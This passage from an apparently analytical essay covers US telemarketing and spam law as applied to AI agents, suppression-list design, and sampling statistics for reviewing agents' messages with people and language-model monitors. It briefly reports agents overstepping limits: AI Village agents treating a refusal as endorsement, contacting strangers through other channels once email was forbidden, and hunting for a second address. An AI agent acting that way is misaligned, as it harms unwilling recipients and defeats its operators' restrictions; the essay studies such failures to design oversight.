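The ruling also covers a live person who uses such a voice to appear to be the speaker, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). So a telemarketer can't avoid the consent rule by having an employee choose the answers while software speaks them.

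Sixteen months later, the Supreme Court weakened the authority of all such rulings in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes. The Court held, six to three, that trial courts in civil enforcement cases must decide for themselves what a statute means, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Seven federal appeals courts had previously treated the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025).

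A defendant can now argue that an AI agent's voice is not "artificial" in the sense Congress meant in 1991, on the grounds that Congress had recordings and crude speech synthesisers in mind and that software which listens and answers is more like a human caller. This seems unlikely to succeed. The statute lists artificial voices as well as prerecorded ones, so "artificial" must cover something other than recordings, most obviously synthetic speech. The argument is slightly stronger for calls to home lines, where the ban concerns a voice used "to deliver a message", which may not describe a conversation. The ban on calls to mobile phones, as Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) paraphrases it, does not have that limit.

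McLaughlin matters more where the FCC added something to the statute. The TCPA requires "prior express consent", and the FCC added the rule that consent to telemarketing must be in writing. The FCC also treats text messages as calls, a view some trial courts have rejected since McLaughlin. The garden centre that texted 300 people on the Do Not Call Registry might therefore owe a great deal in one court and nothing in another.

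### The consent rules in December 2026

In December 2023, the FCC decided that a person's written consent to automated sales calls could cover only one seller at a time. It wanted to stop comparison websites from treating a single click as consent to calls from hundreds of "marketing partners". The Eleventh Circuit vacated this one-to-one rule in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* in January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect. The court reasoned that consent in the TCPA has its ordinary meaning, and that a person can agree to hear from several companies at once. A deployer can therefore still rely on a form that names many companies, if the form is clear enough. But an AI agent that obtains a list of people who supposedly consented usually can't tell from the list what they saw when they clicked.

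In 2024 the FCC adopted a "revoke all" rule, under which refusing one automated call or text from a company would have ended all of its automated calls and texts that require consent. Someone who replied "stop" to a payment reminder would also have stopped receiving fraud alerts. The FCC delayed this rule twice, the second time until 31 January 2027. It then changed the rule, effective 25 November 2026. As Gayed (2026) pointed out in *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, the original version was never in force.

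The law firm Wiley summarises the new version in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. A company may treat a refusal of an informational message as covering only that category of message. A refusal of a sales message still covers all of the company's automated sales calls and texts. A company may also restrict how people withdraw consent, by designating one or more of these methods:

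- a voice or key-press menu during the call
- a standard word, such as "stop" or "unsubscribe", in reply to a text
- a website or telephone number

A company that designates a method for refusing further calls or texts must explain it clearly in the call or text. If the company designates no method, it must accept a refusal made in any reasonable way.

The National Consumer Law Center supported letting people refuse by category only if companies also offered an automatic way to refuse everything. The FCC adopted the change without that condition and asked for further comments on it, with replies due by 28 December. In October 2025, when the FCC was first considering changes, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) defended opt-outs as one of the few ways people can stop unwanted calls on their own.

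The September draft of the order, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), explains why companies wanted to designate a method. They often had to process unusual refusals by hand, and one commenter accused litigants of choosing ambiguous phrases that automated systems would miss. These reasons are much weaker for a company that deploys an AI agent, because a language model that can write fluent English should also be able to recognise refusals that don't use the word "stop".

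Relying on the new permission would also be risky. The TSR separately protects anyone who has "stated" that they do not want a seller's calls, and it does not require particular words. Under McLaughlin, courts need not follow the FCC's lenient readings any more than its strict ones, so a court could still decide that a clear refusal made some other way ends consent under the statute.

The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, made the most direct attempt to loosen the rule on AI voices. On 31 August 2026, it asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI-generated voices in non-sales calls to mobile phones without prior consent. Its proposal included call limits and opt-outs (The Dispute Index, *Political AI robocalls without consent*, 2026). The group said the change would help political organisations communicate. The National Consumer Law Center opposed it, arguing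 that people would get more unwanted calls and that imitations of familiar voices could spread misinformation (Rouzer, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026).

The FCC could have ruled in late October, before the midterm elections, but it does not seem to have issued a decision. The consent requirement still applies unless the FCC grants the request. Courts might also reject an exemption. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down an exception to the same ban that allowed calls to collect government-backed debts, because the exception favoured one kind of speech over others. An exemption for political calls alone would arguably do the same.

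In the same notice, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the FCC asked for comment on a petition from Joe Shields about people who approve messages in name only. In some texting systems, a person's only job is to click "send", thousands of times an hour. At 3,600 texts an hour, the person has one second for each. Shields wants the FCC to declare that such a system is an autodialler and therefore needs consent. If the FCC agreed, a deployer could not avoid the consent rule for its AI agent by adding an employee who clicks without reading.

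### One seller and fifty AI agents

DISH and its order-entry retailers each kept their own list of people who had refused calls, so a person who told one retailer to stop could still get calls from another. The TSR forbids a call to anyone who has refused calls "by or on behalf of the seller whose goods or services are being offered". Easterbrook held that DISH and the retailers were collectively one seller because the retailers were DISH's legal agents. Otherwise, he wrote, a household could receive "endless calls" for DISH's service, as long as each came from a different retailer.

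DISH replied that its failure to combine the lists was a single continuing violation, which the FTC Act counts once per day. Easterbrook rejected this too. Keeping separate lists is not in itself illegal, but each call to someone who has refused is a separate violation of the rule.

Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents that make sales calls, each with its own memory. Every week the dialling system assigns each customer to one of them at random. A woman tells the first one to stop, and it never rings her again, but the other 49 do not know. If each of them also stops once she has told it to, the number of unwanted calls she can expect after n weeks is

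(N − 1) × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ)

where N is the number of AI agents. With 50 AI agents, she can expect 32 more calls in the first year. On average it would take more than four years before all 50 had heard her refusal. With 500 AI agents, the figure for the first year rises to 49, or nearly one a week.

At $500 each, 32 calls to one person would cost the company $16,000, or up to $48,000 if a judge tripled the damages. The TCPA lets people sue over do-not-call violations once they have received more than one call from the same company within a year, even if each call came from a different AI agent. A judge might well triple the damages, because by the end of the year the company's own records would contain more than 30 refusals by the same person.

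This is an easier case than DISH's, because all 50 AI agents belong to one company and nobody has to prove that they are legal agents. A company that hires three calling services, each with its own AI agents, is a harder case, because Easterbrook left open whether a seller must share refusals with callers who are not its legal agents in the traditional sense. Under the FCC's rules, a refusal of sales calls extends to a company's affiliates only if the consumer would reasonably expect it to. The FCC is also asking whether a separately branded division should count as a separate caller.

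A single AI agent can cause the same problem. Many AI agents have no memory of earlier sessions unless the deployer stores it, so a person contacted by the same agent in 50 sessions may have to refuse 50 times.

### A suppression list that the AI agent cannot skip

The simplest remedy is to give the AI agents shared notes for recording refusals, but this would work only if every agent recorded refusals correctly, read the notes before each message and obeyed them. In the AI Village, agents came to treat a charity's refusal as an endorsement, partly because of their shared chat.

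A more reliable design leaves the decision to the sending software:

1. The AI agents hold no passwords for the email, text or telephone accounts. They submit each message to the sending software, with its recipient and purpose.
2. Immediately before sending, the software puts the address into a standard form and compares it with the suppression list.
3. The software checks how often anyone at the company has already contacted this person and, where the law requires consent, looks for a record of it.
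4. It sends or rejects the message and logs the result.
5. Replies reach the software before they reach an AI agent. A reply such as "stop" puts the person on the list at once, and any other reply that might be a refusal blocks further messages until somebody has looked at it.

The software should make the comparison just before it sends a message. If it did this when an AI agent queued the message, a refusal on Tuesday would not stop a message queued on Monday for Wednesday. AI agents should be able to add names to the list but not remove them. If they could remove names, a planted instruction, or an agent's mistaken belief that somebody had changed their mind, could undo a refusal.

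Software can act on a refusal within seconds, so the legal deadline of ten business days looks generous. Ten business days is usually two weeks, so an AI agent that follows up every day could send a person 14 more emails after they opt out without breaking CAN-SPAM's deadline. For automated calls and texts, the FCC is considering cutting the deadline to seven business days, as bankers, debt collectors and the National Consumer Law Center jointly proposed. A deployer whose opt-out list updates automatically has no obvious reason to take even seven days.

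### Unclear refusals, second addresses and other channels

The list works only if refusals reach it, and many people do not write "stop". They write "lose my address", or "not now", or ask how the sender got their number. Let p be the chance that a reply is a refusal, c the cost of ignoring a real refusal, and b the value lost by cutting off someone who did not mean to refuse. It is better to treat the reply as a refusal whenever

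p > b ÷ (b + c)

If a wrongly ignored refusal costs $500 and a further sales message is worth $2, the software should stop sending sales messages when the probability that a reply is a refusal exceeds 0.4%. It should therefore stop after almost any reply that could be a refusal.

For other messages, b can be much larger. The FCC revised the "revoke all" rule because a person who refuses payment reminders may still need fraud alerts and appointment reminders. For messages like these, it makes sense to ask what the person meant, but the question must not become another sales attempt. The FCC allows a text confirming a refusal if it contains no marketing, and presumes that the person's earlier consent covers a confirmation sent within five minutes. An AI agent told to retain customers could easily add a discount offer to the confirmation.

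A person may also refuse at one address and then receive a message at another. CAN-SPAM opt-outs apply to email addresses, and an electric-utility association has asked the FCC to confirm that a refusal by telephone covers only the number concerned. The FCC has asked for comments on this, noting that the statute refers to the consent of the "called party", which sounds more like a person than a number. The narrow reading would be a serious weakness in rules for AI agents, because an agent can search for a second address when the first stops working, as Claude Opus 4.5 searched GitHub for Rob Pike's address.

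The deployer can instead record refusals by person, and link every address it knows to that person. This will sometimes block messages to someone else with the same name, which does little harm if the messages are sales email. Telephone numbers also change hands, and the previous owner's consent does not carry over to the new one. The FCC runs a Reassigned Numbers Database that callers can use to check whether a number has been reassigned.

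The hardest problem is applying a refusal to other channels. The law mostly treats refusals of email and telephone calls separately, but a person who writes "leave me alone" has not limited the refusal to one channel. A single suppression list can cover every channel that the sending software controls, but not the contact forms, comment sections and social networks that an AI agent can reach through a web browser. When the AI Village's operators forbade unsolicited email, their AI agents turned to strangers' software projects the same day. A deployer that wants its list to be reliable should therefore also restrict which websites the AI agent can post to.

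### Limits on how often and how many

A limit on volume can protect people whom nobody has contacted yet, which a suppression list cannot do. Some American rules already set such a limit for each recipient. A bank that texts fraud alerts to a mobile phone under the FCC's exemption may send at most three messages about an event over three days. A debt collector is presumed to break the federal collection rules if it telephones somebody more than seven times in seven days about one debt.

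The sending software can apply similar limits, but it has to count the messages each person receives across all AI agents and channels. Otherwise, 50 AI agents with a limit of three messages each could send one person 150 messages.

For AI agents, a limit on new recipients may matter even more. Suppose the garden centre had let its AI agent write to at most 20 new people a day. The agent would still have emailed strangers, but reaching all 4,500 would have taken 225 days, and a manager who checked the log every Monday could have caught the mistake after at most 140 of them. The garden centre could raise the limit gradually as long as complaints stayed rare. Some messages, such as a product recall, have to reach thousands of people at once, so staff need a way to lift the limit that the AI agent cannot use.

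### Thank-you notes, research requests and complaints to officials

CAN-SPAM's main duties apply only to commercial email, so when Guido van Rossum replied "Stop" to a thank-you note he had received, his reply probably had no effect under that statute. Canada's consent rule is also limited to commercial messages. British rules on email marketing cover somewhat more, because they treat a charity's or political party's promotion of its aims as marketing, but they would not cover a simple thank-you.

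The result is the opposite for phone calls, and the difference has little to do with how annoying the message is. The TCPA bans nearly all artificial-voice calls to mobile phones without consent, whatever their purpose, which is why the Club for Growth needed an exemption. If the AI Village had called Pike's mobile and thanked him in a synthetic voice, it could have owed him $500.

Research requests can cost their recipients money even when they contain no sales pitch. In 2021, researchers at Princeton sent automated emails asking website operators how they handled requests for personal data under privacy laws. The emails appeared to come from ordinary people and cited legal deadlines. Some recipients took them for the first step towards a lawsuit and consulted lawyers. The lead researcher apologised and stopped the study. The university's ethics board had decided beforehand that it was not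 research on human subjects, apparently because the questions were about websites. An AI agent gathering information for a report could send the same kind of email without anyone reviewing it first.

Complaints to officials differ from other messages because the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. A deployer that sincerely objects to a planning decision may say so, and probably may use an AI agent to write the letter. The danger is that agents will send too many complaints or use false names. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on its 2017 internet rules were fake. British freedom-of-information law offers a more useful test for volume. A public authority may refuse a vexatious request, and tribunals judging whether a request is vexatious consider the burden it imposes, the requester's motive, the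 request's value, and any harassment of staff.

Extending CAN-SPAM to every email would close the gap, but it would also regulate letters to newspapers, appeals for help and reports of software faults. American courts protect such speech more strongly than advertising, so they might strike down a broad statute. For now, deployers have to set most of these limits themselves.

Deployers should honour a refusal whatever the message is about. People who have told a sender to stop are annoyed to hear from it again even if it isn't selling anything, and honouring the refusal takes the deployer little effort once a suppression list exists. A strict ban on first contact, however, would block useful messages. An AI agent that discovers a security flaw in someone's software ought to be able to warn them, even though they never asked to hear from it. A low limit on the number of new recipients would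 allow that warning while preventing the agent from sending hundreds of thank-you notes. The deployer could also require a reason for each first contact that is specific to the recipient, such as a flaw in their software, rather than a general wish to be kind.

Messages to officials need a different rule, because an official should not be able to escape criticism by asking for it to stop. A deployer could have its agent send one complaint about each matter to the office responsible, and leave any further letters to a person.

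## How many messages to read, and which ones

A court ordered DISH to hire a compliance expert and let the expert decide how many calls to listen to and how to choose them. A deployer that cannot read all of its AI agent's messages has to make the same decisions. Existing practice is more useful for deciding which messages to read than how many, since most firms seem to review as many as they can afford.

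### Contact centres and brokerage firms

Contact centres usually have staff listen to a small share of calls and score them against a checklist. Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* puts the share at 2% to 5%. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) both put it below 5%. These are rules of thumb, but *LogiDebrief* (2025) gives a measured figure for an American emergency-call centre, where staff reviewed 3.32% of calls, or 2,000 to 2,300 a month. Each review took an average of 11.5 minutes, or roughly 400 hours a month in total, and the centre still had a backlog.

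A percentage is a poor target because how much a reader can learn from a random sample depends mainly on the number of messages in it. Three per cent of 1,000 messages is 30, which is enough to notice only very common faults. Three per cent of 200,000 is 6,000, which may be more than the deployer needs.

The most detailed rules on reviewing messages come from the US securities industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under government supervision, once required firms to review all correspondence about securities transactions. In 1998, after email had made this difficult, it began letting each firm design its own review.

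FINRA's current rule, *3110. Supervision*, still requires firms to check incoming and outgoing correspondence for customer complaints, instructions, money and securities, and certain regulated subjects. For everything else, a firm may decide how much to review based on risk. A firm that does not review all correspondence before sending it must train its staff, document the training and check that they follow the procedures. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

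Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), firms may review a random percentage of messages, search for suspicious words, or do both. FINRA suggests combining the two, because a word search can miss text in images and employees can avoid the listed words. It sets no minimum percentage and requires only that the amount be reasonable for the firm. An employee with a disciplinary record may need closer review, and employees may not review their own messages unless the firm has no reasonable alternative. Firms must also be able to review messages in every language they use with the public, which would be difficult for a firm whose AI agent answers customers in whatever language they write.

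Most brokerage firms' messages go through software that flags a few for a person to read. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), an unflagged message can count as reviewed even though no person has read it, as long as the software records that it screened the message. But the supervisor remains responsible if badly chosen criteria make the system inadequate.

FINRA's refusal to say how many messages a firm should review has annoyed some in the industry. In 2013 the president of Wilson-Davis, a firm with about 36 representatives, read 100 random emails one week and, the next week, emails that contained any of 24 search terms. FINRA considered both reviews inadequate because the random sample was too small and took no account of who had written the emails, and because two of the search terms produced most of the flags. The firm paid a $32,500 fine in 2019 without admitting or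 denying the findings. In BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* (2019), Bill Singer asked how many emails would have been reasonable and complained that FINRA's guidance in effect defined a reasonable percentage as a reasonable percentage.

Some arithmetic supports Singer. Suppose all 36 representatives send equally many emails, and one of them misleads customers in every tenth email. One email in 360 is then misleading, and a random sample of 100 has a 24% chance of including at least one. With a batch every two weeks, the president would come across one after about eight weeks on average. The sample was therefore slow but of some use against a persistent offender, though it would have been much worse at catching someone who rarely misled customers.

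These rules bind only brokerage firms, though FINRA expects them to cover AI agents too. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, reminded firms that the existing rules still apply, and warned that AI agents may exceed the authority their users intended and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists what FINRA now describes as good monitoring: logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular checks by people.

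### What a sample without violations supports

Singer's question has a more general answer. Let p be the violation rate, and suppose that a reader picks messages at random and recognises every violation. Each message has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that n messages are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The deployer wants n to be large enough that, if the violation rate were p or higher, a clean sample would turn up at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

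n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a violation rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the reader must read 299 messages. If all 299 are clean, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. This does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the deployer already knew. For low rates, n is close to 3 ÷ p, which is easier to remember.

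| Violation rate to rule out | Clean messages needed | Violations this rate would mean in 200,000 | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10,000 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 20 | 499 hours |

A deployer that reads 2,995 messages and finds no violations has good evidence that its AI agent is fairly reliable, but as the third column shows, the agent could still be committing almost 200 violations a month. If these were illegal texts at $500 each, they would cost the deployer up to $100,000 a month.

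Even good AI agents often fail such a test. If the true violation rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 messages has a 78% chance of containing at least one violation. Finding one violation in 299 supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1.6%. To allow for one violation and still claim a rate below 1%, a deployer needs to read 473 messages, or 628 to allow for two. The deployer has to choose the sample size and the allowed number of violations before reading any messages. Otherwise it could keep adding messages until the result looked acceptable.

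The sample also has to be larger if the reader misses some violations. For a 1% violation rate, it has to grow from 299 to 332 if the reader recognises only nine violations in ten, and to double if the reader recognises only half. A reader who sees only the text of an email, and not the suppression list or the customer's earlier replies, could easily miss half.

### Errors that come in batches

The formula treats each message as a separate piece of evidence. This is a reasonable approximation for a hundred human callers with different habits, but an AI agent uses the same model, instructions and data for thousands of messages. A wrong price in its spreadsheet can end up in every offer it sends. Errors can also spread from one AI agent to another, as they did in the AI Village.

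Suppose that a reader saves time by opening ten of an AI agent's sessions and reading about 30 messages in each, 299 in all. Survey statisticians measure how much information this loses with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of messages in each cluster (a session, in this case), and ρ is the correlation between messages in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, a bad message doesn't make the others in its session any more likely to be bad. If ρ is 1, the messages in a session are either all good or all bad. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, so the 299 messages provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. If all 299 are clean, they support the claim that the violation rate is below about 9%, though the deployer may have thought they showed it was below 1%.

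The deployer could make up for this by reading about 2,900 messages from 97 sessions. Reading one message from each of 299 sessions is much less work, provided the deployer selects sessions in proportion to their length so that every message has the same chance of being read. The deployer also can't estimate ρ from a sample with no violations, so it should assume that violations cluster until it has found some and can check.

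If the reader draws individual messages at random from the whole month, clusters of similar errors do not bias the result for that month. But most deployers also want to know about next month, when a newly loaded spreadsheet can spoil thousands of messages. Last month's sample contains no evidence about that spreadsheet. A call centre's record is a better guide to its future, because a hundred people rarely change their habits on the same day.

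### Messages, conversations, tasks and versions

A reader can find a missing opt-out link in a single email, but needs the whole conversation to find an ignored refusal. The AI agent's third message may look polite, and only the customer's earlier "lose my address" makes it a violation. In the garden centre example, a reader might have approved each of the 4,500 emails individually, because the fault was in the choice of recipients. The reader would notice that only by comparing the emails with the task the company had set.

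Counting conversations instead of messages also changes the sample size and the violation rate. If the 200,000 messages form 40,000 conversations of five messages each, a reviewer has to read 299 conversations, or 1,495 messages, and find no violations to support a claim that fewer than 1% of conversations contain one. If each bad conversation contains one bad message, a rate of 1% of conversations equals 0.2% of messages. A deployer that reports a violation rate should therefore state whether it counted messages or conversations.

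A single verdict on a whole conversation does not show where it went wrong, so *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a benchmark of calls to health insurers, splits each call into phases and judges each one separately. Automated reviewers can also make more mistakes on long conversations. In *LogiDebrief*, the success rate of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, fell from about 78% to 42% as emergency calls grew from 1,800 to 3,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Newer models handle long texts better, but deployers should still test their automated reviewers on their longest conversations.

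An agent sends far too many messages for its deployer to read them all. The deployer should decide how many to read based on the agent's version, meaning its particular combination of model and instructions. When the version changes, clean samples from the old one are no longer good evidence. The brokerage firm MCAP relied on similarly outdated evidence when it tested its controls against money laundering. FINRA (2026) fined the firm $15,000, partly because its tests in 2023 and 2024 examined the controls as they had been in 2020 and 2021, before the business changed.

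If a person reads a random share s of the messages as they go out, an AI agent with a new fault will have sent, on average, 1 ÷ s bad messages by the time the reader sees one. A monthly sample of 2,995 is a share of 1.5%, which means about 67 bad messages. If the deployer reads 20% in the first days after a change, the average falls to five. The deployer can reduce the share again as clean messages accumulate. The sample should include messages from late in long sessions, where the AI Village's false claims tended to appear.

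### Adding an automated reviewer

A second language model can read all 200,000 messages and flag the suspicious ones for a person. Suppose 200 messages are violations, and the model flags 90% of them along with 1% of the good messages. It then flags 180 violations and 1,998 good messages, and misses 20 violations. A person can read the 2,178 flagged messages in about 36 hours, and about one in twelve will be a violation, compared with one in a thousand in a random sample. This is a large improvement if the person reads the flagged messages carefully.

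Brokerage firms have often failed at this step. A representative of Great Point Capital sent more than a thousand emails with misleading claims about investments, dozens of which falsely described him as an investment banker. The firm's software flagged 130 of them, and supervisors marked all 130 as compliant, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*. The software therefore flagged at most 13% of the misleading emails. The firm paid $250,000 in a settlement that also covered its monitoring of trades.

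Other firms had too many alerts or too few readers. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed in April 2026 to pay a $3.25 million fine after failing to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about one representative's customers. FINRA records that the firm had already paid over $55 million to customers who complained. Raymond James paid $2 million over an email system that had left millions of messages without meaningful review for nine years. InvestmentNews' *Finra fines Raymond James $2 million over emails* reported that the firm's search terms were poorly designed and that it had put too few people on the team reading flagged emails. When eleven alerts in twelve are false, a tired reader will start to expect the next one to be false.

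Checking the messages that the automated reviewer did not flag is much harder. The 20 violations it missed are among 197,822 unflagged messages, or about one in 9,900. By the clean-sample formula, a reader would need a random sample of about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding even one violation. (The exact figure is nearer 27,500, because the sample would be a sizeable share of the unflagged messages.) Reading 30,000 messages would take about 500 hours, and a deployer who found one violation still wouldn't know whether there were five others or fifty.

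The deployer can test the reviewer with less effort by planting violations. If the deployer writes 200 messages with known faults and the reviewer catches 180, its detection rate on faults of that kind is probably between 85% and 93%. The rate may be lower for an AI agent's own faults, because people plant the faults they have thought of, and these may be more obvious than the ones an agent makes. Real violations from complaints and earlier samples make better test cases, though a new deployer has few of them.

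### How well language models recognise violations

McKinsey reports that a financial services company's automated reviewer was more than 90% accurate on its main quality measures. However, accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. In the example above, a reviewer that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. The deployer needs to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

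Detection rates can be very low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), language models reviewing AI agents that handled transactions for real customers over several turns of conversation caught about one defect in five. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would find 40 of the 200 violations. The paper calculates that if such a reviewer flags 10% of conversations, the true share with defects could be from 29% to 56%.

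One reason is that the text often doesn't contain the deciding fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a content-only checker on cases where a violation could depend on hidden details, such as who was allowed to see a document. The checker's alarms were correct 96% of the time, but it found only 40% of the violations. A better language model would not solve this, since nobody can tell from an email's text that its recipient opted out last week. The deployer has to give the reviewer the relevant records or have ordinary software check those facts.

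Training a model for the specific task helps. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations in which AI agents broke a company's guidelines, and tested whether language models could detect and locate the violations. A small model trained on such data did better than leading general models, including in kinds of business it had not seen in training. Because the violations were artificial, the small model may have partly learned to recognise how the researchers generated them, so its advantage could shrink on real conversations. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) similarly found that a small specialised model was competitive with much larger ones at a lower cost. Ready-made safety filters did poorly in that study, probably because they are designed to detect dangerous content. A message can break a rule without being dangerous, as when an email omits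 the postal address that CAN-SPAM requires.

These results come from different tasks, and some of the models are already out of date, so a deployer cannot assume a detection rate from them. The 90% in the example may be right for a missing disclosure but far too high for a false statement about a customer's account. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022), a survey of contact-centre executives, made the same point before language models became common in the industry, predicting that centres would still need to understand sampling well enough to check automated scores against manual ones.

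### When both models make the same mistake

A deployer might hope to catch the remaining violations with a second automated reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of violations independently, both miss only 1%, or two of the 200. But suppose the correlation between their misses is 0.7. The chance that both miss the same violation is then

0.1² + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.3%

which is about 15 of the 200. The second reviewer would find five of the 20 violations that the first one missed, instead of 18.

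Research from the past two years suggests that high correlations between models' errors are realistic. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. By the design effect formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

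Using a reviewer model from a different developer than the AI agent's model probably helps, but less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), 15 models from five families judged the same claims. Mixing families lowered the correlation of errors, but it did not reduce the cases in which both models accepted a false claim and rejected the true one. Anyone who looks only for disagreement between the two models will miss these cases.

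A different kind of reviewer isn't necessarily better either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised "decision models" from two suppliers, and found that both kinds tended to make errors on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to high effort. According to the paper, human raters may also have disagreed on some of these cases, so the true overlap in errors could be smaller.

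None of these experiments tested the most relevant case here, where one model reviews emails that another model wrote for real recipients. The overlap may well be higher there, because whatever led the first model to write a false sentence may also lead the second to accept it. The best second check therefore uses different information, such as the customer database, the suppression list or recipients' replies, which can show that a message is wrong even if every language model would approve it.

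### Correcting an estimated rate

The share of messages that an automated reviewer flags is not the violation rate. In the example it flags 1.089% of messages, although only 0.1% are violations. Let f be the share it flags, d its detection rate, a its false-alarm rate and v the true violation rate. The flags consist of detected violations and false alarms, so

f = d × v + a × (1 − v)

and therefore

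v = (f − a) ÷ (d − a)

With the figures above, v = (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the correct value. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language models, and estimate d and a from messages that people have labelled. The second also gives a confidence interval and a way to choose which examples to label so that the interval is narrower.

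The correction works best when the thing being counted is common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied this kind of correction to 2,977 British police incident logs. The model had flagged vulnerability too often, and the correction lowered the estimate for every type, but the confidence intervals for the rarer types remained wide.

The formula is almost unusable when violations are as rare as one in a thousand messages. If the false-alarm rate were 0.8% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply about 650 violations instead of 200. If it were 1.1%, the formula would give a negative number. The deployer would have to label about 150,000 good messages, three quarters of the month's total, to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

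The deployer can avoid this by having people read all the flagged messages. If they confirm 180 violations and the reviewer detects 90%, the total is 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200, whatever the false-alarm rate. The total still depends heavily on the detection rate. If the reviewer detected only 20%, 180 confirmed violations would mean 900 in total. If the reviewer flags nothing, no formula can estimate the total. *Catching One in Five* encountered this in one set of conversations and concluded that only independent human data could put a limit on the true rate.

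*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports such figures sensibly. It first counts the violations that software can verify mechanically, and uses a language model only for the remaining cases. Its main results are the mechanical count and the uncorrected total, with the corrected figure as a check on both. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which allows for errors that cluster within a task.

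### A month's plan for 200,000 messages

To combine these methods, a deployer could first use ordinary software to check every message for whatever it can verify, such as the suppression list, the opt-out link and the time of day. An automated reviewer would then read the rest of the content. Finally, people would read the messages in the table, spending three minutes on each message of the most serious kind and one minute on each of the others.

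| Group | Messages in the group | Messages a person reads | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest kind, before sending | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Flagged by the automated reviewer | about 2,200 | all of them | 37 |
| First contacts with strangers | 20,000 | 1,000 | 17 |
| First messages after a change of version | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17 |
| Everything outside the gravest kind | 199,000 | 2,995, purely at random | 50 |

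This comes to about 8,200 messages and 171 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a month. Reading everything would take 21 employees. The sample is 4.1% of all messages, within the range that contact centres already manage. These numbers are only illustrative, and a deployer whose AI agent writes mostly to strangers would have to shift more of the hours to reading those messages.

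The most serious messages are those in which a single mistake could badly hurt someone, such as safety advice or a reply to a person who mentions an illness. The sending software should identify these, like other messages that need approval, from the task and the customer's record.

The purely random part is needed, even though most of its messages will be fine, because it is the only part from which the deployer can estimate the overall violation rate. Suppose the reader finds three violations among the 2,995 random messages and ten among the 1,000 first contacts. The random part alone gives an estimated rate of 0.1%, or about 200 violations a month, though the true number could be anywhere from 40 to 580. Combining the two samples would give 0.33%, or about 650 violations, which is too high because the combined sample has far too many first contacts.

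The random part also provides a rough check on the automated reviewer. If the reviewer detects one violation in five, it misses 160 of the 200, and there is a 91% chance that the random sample contains at least one of them. If it detects 90% and misses 20, the chance is 26%. The deployer would probably discover a very poor reviewer within a month, but might not notice a slow decline in the detection rate from 90% to 80%.

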